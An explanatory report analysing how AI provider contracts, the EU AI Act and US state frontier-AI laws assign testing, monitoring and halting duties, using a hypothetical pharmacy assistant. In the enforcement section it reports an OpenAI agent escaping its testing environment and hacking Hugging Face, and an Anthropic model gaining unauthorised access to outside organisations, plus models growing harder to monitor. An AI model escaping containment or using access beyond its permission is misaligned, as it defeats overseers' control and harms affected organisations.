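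If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Anthropic doesn't specify which sanction applies to which breach. A blocked output is not in itself a breach. Security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic may set different restrictions for some government customers.

### What providers may do and what they must do

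Providers don't have to use most of the safety powers they reserve in these contracts. The clearest example is OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which govern tools that other companies connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI may review or test an app at any time and remove it for any reason, but it is "not obligated to monitor Apps or their content". AWS tells Bedrock customers that it "might implement" automated detection of abuse, including breaches of a model maker's own policy.

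Anthropic states in its usage policy that a Safeguards Team detects and monitors violations, and OpenAI makes a similar statement in its own. The earlier cases show that both companies do this work. But Anthropic doesn't promise customers in its commercial terms that it will read a flagged message within a day, or at all. If Provider A sold on those terms and nobody looked at the flags on the poisoner's questions, the pharmacy firm would have no obvious claim against Provider A.

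Model providers have good reason not to promise monitoring, because no classifier catches everything and they would risk a claim every time one missed something. They could still promise a process, such as a staffed contact point and a maximum time for answering urgent reports. Cloud providers often make similar promises about how quickly they will respond to a fault.

The power to suspend is also discretionary. Nothing in OpenAI's 2025 agreement would have required it to cut off the maker of the Kumma bear, before or after the consumer group's report. The agreement does commit OpenAI to a gentler suspension procedure than Anthropic's. If one end user breaks the rules or creates an emergency, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer is slow. When OpenAI suspends a customer to deal with an emergency, it must make reasonable efforts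 to keep the suspension narrow.

Anthropic makes no such commitment to keep suspensions narrow. It may also suspend a customer if serving them would become materially more expensive, a reason unrelated to safety, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It must give 30 days' notice of a planned termination, unless the law forbids it to continue providing the service.

### Passing the rules down the line

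A provider often has a contract only with its direct customer, so it relies on a flow-down clause, a term that makes the customer impose the same rules on its own customers. These clauses vary in how much they require.

The mildest version appears in Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who got Claude through Google's cloud. These customers had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own users complied. To help it monitor compliance, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's usage, but no customer content. Usage volume is very weak evidence of what anybody asked.

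OpenAI's 2025 agreement goes further, since the customer must not "permit" end users to break the rules. That plainly covers a firm that learns of misuse and lets it continue. It is less clear whether a firm permits misuse it never noticed, so the clause may give firms little reason to look for it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a full flow-down clause for a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must disclose that AI generated the speech, must not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of the speech's origin, and must require their end users to follow the same rules. OpenAI could use the same kind of clause for higher-stakes uses, for example by requiring a medical developer to contractually oblige its clinics to report dangerous answers.

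Resellers also pass providers' terms on to their customers. Carahsoft, which sells software to US government agencies, attaches a version of Anthropic's terms that keeps the usage policy but limits an agency's data-protection duties to those under federal law. Its version of OpenAI's agreement repeats OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety measures. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, and OpenAI now requires approval for routers as well, so both companies can insist on their rules before a seller starts selling.

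### Who pays whom

Suppose the pharmacy firm pays Provider A $3,000 a month under Anthropic's contract terms. The assistant misses a drug interaction, a patient bleeds, and a court orders the firm to pay $900,000.

The firm may want Provider A to contribute, because the model made the mistake. Anthropic's indemnity won't help, because it covers only intellectual-property claims, such as an allegation that an output copied somebody's book. If the firm claimed for breach of contract, it could recover at most $36,000, the previous 12 months' fees. It would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic doesn't promise accurate outputs and makes the customer responsible for evaluating them.

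Suppose the patient sues Provider A instead, and the pharmacy had stopped reviewing the assistant's answers. That breaks the usage policy, so the firm has to defend Provider A and pay the judgment. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm could owe the full $900,000 for a mistake made in a pharmacy it doesn't run. It would owe less to the extent that the claim arose from Provider A's own breach or violation of law.

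OpenAI's 2025 agreement is harsher on this point. It requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's application, even if nobody broke a rule. A customer that followed every instruction could still have to pay for OpenAI's defence.

OpenAI uses its indemnity to encourage caution. A customer loses the indemnity for outputs if it disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant safety features. This is a sensible incentive, but the indemnity covers only intellectual-property claims. A medical developer gets no similar reward for leaving medical safeguards on.

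OpenAI sets an even lower limit, $100, on its total liability to a developer who connects a tool to ChatGPT. If the pharmacy firm offered its medicines database this way, it would also have to leave out the record reader, because such tools may not handle health information protected under US privacy law.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for model makers to shift liability. The indemnities and caps divide losses between the companies that accepted them. Liability law determines what an injured patient can recover.

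### Why the patient can't enforce the contract

The rule that a qualified person must review medical advice is meant to protect the patient. But if the pharmacy ignores it, the patient usually can't sue anyone for breaking it, because one company made that promise to another.

California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. It lets an outsider enforce a contract if the parties made it expressly for that person's benefit. OpenAI's 2025 agreement rules this out by stating that no third party gets any right to bring a claim. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such clause, and its usage policy describes the high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals". A patient's lawyer could cite that phrase, but it probably wouldn't be enough, since many business contracts contain rules that help outsiders without giving them a right to sue.

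That leaves the provider as the only party likely to enforce the rule, and it may have little reason to. It may not know about the breach, or the customer may be large. If the provider and the pharmacy do have a dispute, both providers' terms send most disputes to arbitration, a private process that the patient has no right to join. The patient may never learn that the pharmacy was supposed to have a human check the advice, although evidence of the broken rule might help in an ordinary negligence claim.

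### Terms that change on 30 days' notice

Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. It can't apply changes retroactively, and it says it will email customers about updates. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes it judges to be material and can make others immediately. Developers of ChatGPT apps get 15 days' notice. A customer who dislikes a change can leave, but that is a limited remedy for a firm that has spent a year tuning and testing its product on one model.

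Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if OpenAI and the customer have both signed an order form, later updates to the agreement generally don't apply to that form, except updates that the law requires or that cover newly launched services. The order form also overrides the standard agreement where they conflict. Customers who order through an automatic web page don't get this protection from updates, so the customers with the most bargaining power have the most stable rules.

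Large customers and government customers can also negotiate the substance of the rules. OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its usage rules after reviewing the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic's tailored government contracts serve a similar purpose, although its dispute with the US military showed how badly such a negotiation can go.

A pharmacy software firm with ten employees is unlikely to get a higher liability cap or an indemnity for injuries. It may do better with requests that are easy for the provider to grant, such as a named contact for urgent reports, a chance to block one user before the provider suspends the whole account, and a warning when safeguards change. Both sides should sign any change they agree on, because under Anthropic's terms an individual change has no effect otherwise. The firm can also compare contracts before choosing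 a supplier, when it has more influence than it would arguing about one afterwards.

### The case for contracts

A good argument for letting providers write the rules themselves is that they learn about new kinds of misuse before legislators do and can respond in weeks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes regular updates to the usage policy as the company learns how people use its models. For example, Anthropic published its 2026 machinery rules 35 days before they took effect, and they applied in every country where it sells Claude. OpenAI could likewise apply its child-safety rules to a toymaker in Singapore without waiting for Singapore to pass a law on talking toys.

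This speed also lets providers relax rules. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic's November 2026 policy dropped a blanket ban on personalised appeals to voters but kept the bans on deceiving them. The new rule may well be better, since campaigns have long written different letters to different people. But Anthropic made the change for all its customers without needing outside approval. The high-risk rules for professional tools also changed, twice in about 14 months.

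Contracts have worked best for prohibiting uses and cutting off access. They work much less well for imposing duties on the provider, because the provider drafts them. A customer of ordinary size cannot add a term that requires Anthropic or OpenAI to investigate a report by a set deadline. A law can impose that duty and give a regulator or an injured person the right to enforce it.

### The pharmacy assistant's contracts

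Suppose Provider A sells on Anthropic's current terms and Provider B on OpenAI's. Anthropic's high-risk rules don't cover general information, such as an answer to a pharmacist who asks whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact. The rules probably do apply if the assistant reads a patient's dispensing record and advises against ibuprofen for that patient. A pharmacist who reads the answer and can overrule it satisfies the requirement for human review.

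The pharmacy also has to tell the patient that AI helped produce the advice. Only its staff meet the patient, so the firm needs to put this duty in its contract with the pharmacy. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to take part but doesn't require anyone to tell the patient about the AI. Since the pharmacist can't see which model answered, the firm should ask for disclosure every time.

OpenAI also says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and makes customers responsible for complying with the law on medical uses. These terms don't forbid the assistant, but they give the firm very little to rely on if the model proves unsuitable. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer must sign a separate healthcare addendum before sending OpenAI any health information protected under US law. The firm reaches Provider B through a router, so it would have to ask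 whether the router has signed such an addendum and whether the addendum covers the firm's patients.

Approving repeat prescriptions overnight would break both sets of rules unless a pharmacist checked the results before anybody acted on them. Anthropic's high-risk rules exclude an assistant that merely carries out a doctor's earlier decision. That exclusion would cover a program that counts the days since the last prescription, but not a model that weighs up a patient's other medicines, because such a model exercises judgement about an individual.

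Even if everyone obeys these contracts, several jobs belong to nobody:

- Nobody has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original to find out whether the training weakened its refusals. The firm must evaluate the outputs for its own use, which it could do without ever asking how to make a poison.
- Provider A doesn't have to announce a changed safeguard. OpenAI has to tell customers about an update that materially reduces what the service can do, but a model that has become more willing to guess may not count.
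- A pharmacy that catches a dangerous answer doesn't have to report it to the firm, and the firm doesn't have to report it to Provider A. If another customer has already found the same fault, Provider A doesn't have to warn the firm.
- Neither provider has to read an urgent warning within any set time, and the firm doesn't have to keep someone on duty at night to receive one.
- If Provider A halts the model for safety reasons, nothing in its contract stops the router from sending the next question to Provider B.
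- The firm doesn't have to keep its logs for any minimum period, or use them to find patients who received bad advice.

The firm can fill some of these gaps itself. In its contract with the pharmacies, it can require them to report dangerous answers the same day and to phone affected patients. It can also commit to keeping logs for a year and answering its emergency line at night. It can run the comparison of the two models at its own expense. But it can't make Provider A warn it about a fault that another customer has found.

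## What does EU law require of each party?

A law can impose duties on a model's maker that a small customer could never negotiate. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It assigns each duty to a role, so a company first has to work out which roles it has. Suppose the pharmacy firm's customers are in Ireland.

The Act treats a model separately from a product built on it. Provider A trained its model and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The firm bought the model but sells the assistant under its own name, so it is the provider of an AI system. The pharmacies are deployers. A company can be both a model provider and a system provider, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

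Most duties on system providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's summary, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for loans. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a surgical robot, that EU safety law already covers.

The numbers in the table are articles of the Act.

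| Role | Testing | Monitoring | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No specific duty | No specific duty | Must comply if the Commission restricts or recalls the model (93) |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and assess risks across the EU (55) | Track and report serious incidents (55) | Reduce systemic risks (55); comply with the Commission's measures (93) |
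| Provider of a high-risk system | Test before sale against measures set in advance (9) | Collect and analyse data on performance (72); report serious incidents (73) | Build in a way to stop it (14); correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules (20) |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No general duty | Watch it in use and keep its logs (26) | Suspend use if it may endanger people (26) |
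| Provider of any other system | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Host, reseller or router of someone else's model | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

A company that resells a finished high-risk system must, among other duties, stop selling it if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. The Act has no matching role for a company that resells access to a model.

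Most wrappers fall in the fifth row. The maker of a coding assistant or a customer-service agent usually has no duty under the Act to test it, although the Act's bans still apply. One ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image app can also violate this ban if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. The app's maker also has to correct observed or reported misuse. So the maker of an ordinary wrapper has to do some testing and monitoring for this one capability, even if another company trained the model.

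### What model providers owe their customers

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most capable models and could do serious harm across the EU. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as carrying systemic risk.

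Under Article 53, model providers must give documentation to companies that build systems on their models, without waiting to be asked. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the rules, this documentation includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of the data used to train and test it.

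That list does not include safety test results. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the firm to meet its own legal duties, so the firm could argue that it needs the results. It would find it harder to demand a comparison of the original model with the firm's tuned copy, because Provider A may never have compared the two.

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model carries systemic risk.

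Companies that believe a model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 can now complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. Complaints are confidential but not anonymous, which may deter a small firm from complaining about a supplier that can suspend its account.

### What the Code of Practice adds

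The articles on models are short, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that summer, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Signatories agree to publish a contact address for companies that build on their models. If such a company needs more information to understand the model or to comply with the Act, the signatory should normally supply it within 14 days. The providers' standard contracts set no response deadline, and this is the closest EU law comes to one. But it applies to requests for information and doesn't oblige anyone to act on a warning about a dangerous answer.

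For models with systemic risk, signatories also agree to keep gathering evidence about how these models behave after release. They can use user feedback, reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. If a signatory puts its model into its own products, it must monitor the model there. Checking what API customers' users type is one of several possible safeguards, and the Code lets the provider choose among them.

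Signatories should tell customers and users how to report serious incidents. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a death has 10 days from then to send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. For other serious injuries, it has 15 days. But if a pharmacy tells only the firm, and the firm tells nobody, Provider A's reporting period never starts.

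The Code also requires a signatory that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable to reduce them before going further, by adding safeguards or, if necessary, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must explain them to the AI Office. Microsoft and Amazon made these commitments for models they provide themselves, so neither has committed to monitoring models it only hosts.

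### Testing, watching and stopping a high-risk product

The provider of a high-risk system must test it for its intended purpose and consider misuse it can reasonably foresee. The provider must also keep collecting data on how the system performs for as long as people use it. The Commission must publish guidance on plans for this monitoring, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it properly. That person must be able to notice when something is going wrong, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them avoid trusting the system too much. This is more demanding than Anthropic's contractual rule that a qualified person must "meaningfully" review medical advice, because the provider would have to show how its screens and controls make a real review possible. However,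 the law does not limit how many answers a pharmacist may approve in an hour.

If the provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall the system and tell the deployers. It can't wait for a regulator's order. In the earlier example, where a new version misses interactions with blood thinners, the firm would have this duty.

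Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. If using the system as instructed may endanger somebody's health, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents to the provider immediately. Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Under the contracts in the previous section, the companies could choose whether to report dangerous answers and whether to keep logs.

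### How a customer becomes a provider

A company can take on a system provider's duties without building anything. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways this can happen:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
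- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a hospital uses a general chat service to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Emergency triage is a high-risk use, so the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chat company stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the hospital comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that this help includes technical documents, information on known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

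The chat company can avoid all these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms, such as OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, might be enough, but no court has decided how clear the statement has to be.

The pharmacy firm is in a weaker position than the hospital. It started with a model rather than a finished system, so the detailed list of help doesn't apply to it. Instead, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. In July 2026 the European Union added AI models to the list of supplies that Article 25(4) covers, and made a breach punishable by a fine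 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard contracts probably don't meet this requirement, since neither company commits in them to providing test results or access for testing. Once the high-risk rules apply, a model provider will have to either offer a fuller agreement to customers with high-risk uses or ban those uses.

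Routers and open models make such agreements harder to arrange. A router supplies a service, so it seems to need an agreement with the firm, but Provider B, which supplies the model behind the router, may not know that the firm exists. The firm would be safest if it fixed in advance which model the router may use and got an agreement that covers it. The exemption for free, open-source tools and components excludes general-purpose models. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download would therefore have to rely on standard terms, and may not know which customers need them.

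The AI Office is allowed to publish model contract terms for some of these suppliers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the office was also writing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The pharmacy firm's busy-hour router is an example.

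### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

A fine-tuner might also become the provider of a new model, with duties under Article 53 and perhaps Article 55. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Customers usually don't know how much computation that was. If they can't find out or estimate it, and the model carries systemic risk, the guidelines instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

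A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter (each learned number in the model) and each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). About two operations go into running the model and four into working out how to adjust it. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/5,600 of the threshold. To reach it, the customer would need about 560 billion tokens. If the pharmacy firm trained the same model three times over on 4,000 answers of 500 tokens each, it would use about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/93,000 of the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the actual compute may be even lower.

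The threshold can be higher when the original figure is known. If Provider A disclosed that it had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model, the threshold would be a third of that, or 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times the substitute figure.

Computation measures how much training somebody did, but a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The earlier experiments showed that training on 100 harmless examples can be enough to severely weaken a model's refusals. A rule based instead on how the behaviour changed would catch such cases, but somebody would have to test the model first.

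The Commission set the threshold high mainly so that most developers could adapt models without an excessive regulatory burden. A firm can also calculate a number in advance, whereas it might argue for months about whether a change was significant. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the AI Office assumed in its preliminary guidelines that no customer's modification yet changed systemic risk significantly, and that few or none reached the threshold. The office intended the rule for larger modifications in the future.

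That assumption looks weaker now that models such as Anthropic's can help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. Removing the safeguards from such a model could change the risk to the public, even if it took little computation.

For a closed model, the high threshold is still defensible because Provider A runs the tuning service and remains responsible for its model's systemic risks, and a pharmacy software firm would be poorly qualified to evaluate weapons risks. The rule works much worse for published weights. Someone can download a model, cheaply remove its refusals and put the result online without becoming a model provider. The original maker may not know.

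A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and the new training data. For models with systemic risk, the preliminary guidelines extended the fine-tuner's duties to the whole model. The final guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

### When the Commission can restrict or recall a model

The Commission can ask a model provider for documents under Article 91, and can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so under Article 92. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then require the provider to comply with its documentation duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary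 and appropriate".

These demands are "requests" under the article, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Article 93 doesn't require anyone to warn the companies that built products on the model. A restriction could therefore affect them as suddenly as the US order on Fable 5 did. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises developers to build their products so that they can switch models by changing a setting. A firm with a medical product would also have to test the replacement model.

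National authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous high-risk system. If the warning about warfarin failed, the Irish authorities would deal with the firm and the AI Office would deal with Provider A. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about the model may ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office supervises both the model and the system when the same company provides them, as with ChatGPT, but national authorities still supervise some areas, including products such as medical devices.

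### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, there were more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that weren't already talking to the office informally. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

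By mid-October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic too, asking about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the documents the companies had volunteered did not satisfy the office. The questions came after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model repository Hugging Face in the summer, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that same season.

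It is disputed whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, since its duties apply to models on the EU market (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines may resolve this, because they count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when that use affects the rights of people in the EU.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Campaigners and researchers were urging the EU to add its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. So far, then, enforcement has concentrated on what happened inside the model companies and has given little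 guidance on who should deal with a fault in a customer's product.

### When each duty begins

In July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need to follow weren't ready. The current dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over model providers; rules on telling people about AI and AI-generated content |
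| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce sexual images without consent or child abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |

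A high-risk system already on the market on its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A machine with fixed software could stay exempt for years. A product built on a hosted frontier model will probably lose the exemption soon, because the model provider retires old versions and the product's maker has to move to a new one. However, a new model may not always count as a significant design change.

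### Which duties apply to the pharmacy assistant?

Giving pharmacists advice about medicines isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the assistant may be a medical device. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The firm's record reader lets the assistant do this. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs outside approval under EU device law, and needing that approval would make the assistant high-risk from August 2028.

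| Party | Role | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, report serious incidents and document it for the firm; written agreement from 2028 |
| Provider B | The same, if its model is as capable | The same, though it may not know the firm |
| Router | No role of its own; supplier to a high-risk system | Probably a written agreement with the firm from 2028 |
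| Pharmacy firm | Provider of a high-risk system, but not of the tuned model | Test, monitor, correct and if necessary withdraw the assistant from 2028 |
| Pharmacies | Deployers | Oversee the assistant, keep logs, report dangers and suspend use from 2028 |
| Patient | Person affected | None; may complain to an authority |

Medical-device law already requires the firm to evaluate the assistant, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. Even after 2028, the firm will report injuries to patients mainly under that law. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide where existing product law protects people well enough that the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

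Without the record reader, the same assistant would look more like a reference book and probably not be high-risk. In that case, the Act would not require anyone to test its answers about warfarin. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the provider is responsible for stating a clear intended purpose, and classification depends on that purpose. This gives a firm a reason to describe its product modestly. If a pharmacy then used the reference version to approve prescriptions, the pharmacy could become the provider of a high-risk system, with testing duties it has no means to carry out.

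EU law leaves some tasks unassigned, even for the record reader after August 2028. Provider A must evaluate its own model, but no article requires it to retest every copy that its customers fine-tune. The firm must test the assistant for its intended use and for foreseeable misuse, which might include someone using a stolen password. A fine-tuner whose product isn't high-risk doesn't have to test for either.

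EU law also doesn't clearly require anyone to look for the poisoner from the earlier example. Provider A's legal duties concern risks much larger than a single murder. The firm has to monitor how well its assistant works and whether it complies with the Act. It could do both without investigating why one account sends questions at two in the morning.

A pharmacy must report a serious incident to the firm, but the firm has no express duty to pass the report on to Provider A, and Provider A has no express duty to alert other customers whose products have the same fault. The written agreement could require both. The Act also does not specify what a router must do when Provider A blocks an answer or withdraws a model for safety reasons, so the router may lawfully send the same question to Provider B unless its contract forbids it.

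## How do US and Asian laws divide the duties?

The United States has no national law like the EU's AI Act, so the duties on AI companies come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the largest models. California's chatbot law and Colorado's law on automated decisions regulate the companies that run AI products or use them to make decisions about people. China and South Korea regulate both model makers and product makers, but impose different duties on them.

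### Laws on the makers of the largest models

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their wording, partly because New York amended its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments aligning the act with California's.

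All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer, which has extra duties, is one that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new frontier model that lists the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures unreleased model weights and responds to incidents.

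These duties cover only catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. Neither a missed warfarin interaction nor a single poisoner with a stolen password comes close to meeting this definition.

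The laws differ mainly in how soon they require incident reports and who checks the developer's work. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, and the Illinois column on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
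|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | The same as New York |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Register with the state | No | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Large developers, every year from 2028 |
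| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

In Illinois, large developers also have until 2028 to publish their frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three laws together have effectively set a national standard, since a frontier developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state.

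None of the three laws specifies a test that a developer must run, but a large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can fine it for failing to. This gives some legal force to promises that the standard contracts leave out. Suppose Provider A's framework commits it to reviewing every request flagged for biological weapons, and Provider A quietly stops doing so. Its customers would have no obvious claim, but New York's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. However, a company can limit its liability by promising less. It only has to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

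Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything like Illinois's audit. The auditor gets unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer complied with the law, including by following its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily.

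### Could these laws cover a fine-tuner, host or router?

A fine-tuner's duties depend on how two definitions combine. The laws count the computation used for a model's original training and for any fine-tuning that the developer later applies to an earlier model. If Provider A used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the pharmacy firm's tuned copy is therefore arguably a frontier model too, although the tuning added only about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

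That doesn't make the firm a frontier developer. California and New York reserve the term for a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm used about one part in 2.8 million of that. Illinois's wording is slightly looser, but it also refers to the computing power the person uses to train the model.

Read strictly, the definitions can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer when two companies split the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company passed that threshold alone. A court might instead count the original training towards the second company's total, since the definition of a frontier model does.

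The deployment duties in California's SB 53 apply only to frontier developers. Hosts and routers such as AWS and OpenRouter do "deploy" models under the law, because they make them available to third parties for use, modification or combination with other software, but that alone does not give them these duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the law as covering companies that trained a high-compute model or began to. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can be frontier developers for models they train themselves, but not for models they only host.

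A clause in both the New York and Illinois texts sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a required disclosure statement. Neither text defines a large frontier model, and "any person" could include a router. But only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so a regulator would probably struggle to fine anyone else.

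Leaving out the intermediaries weakens incident reporting. Suppose AWS finds evidence on Bedrock that someone used an OpenAI model in an attack that injured 60 people. OpenAI's 72 hours to report don't start until it has good reason to believe the incident happened, and none of the laws requires AWS to tell OpenAI. AWS could report the incident itself, because all three states accept reports from the public, but it doesn't have to.

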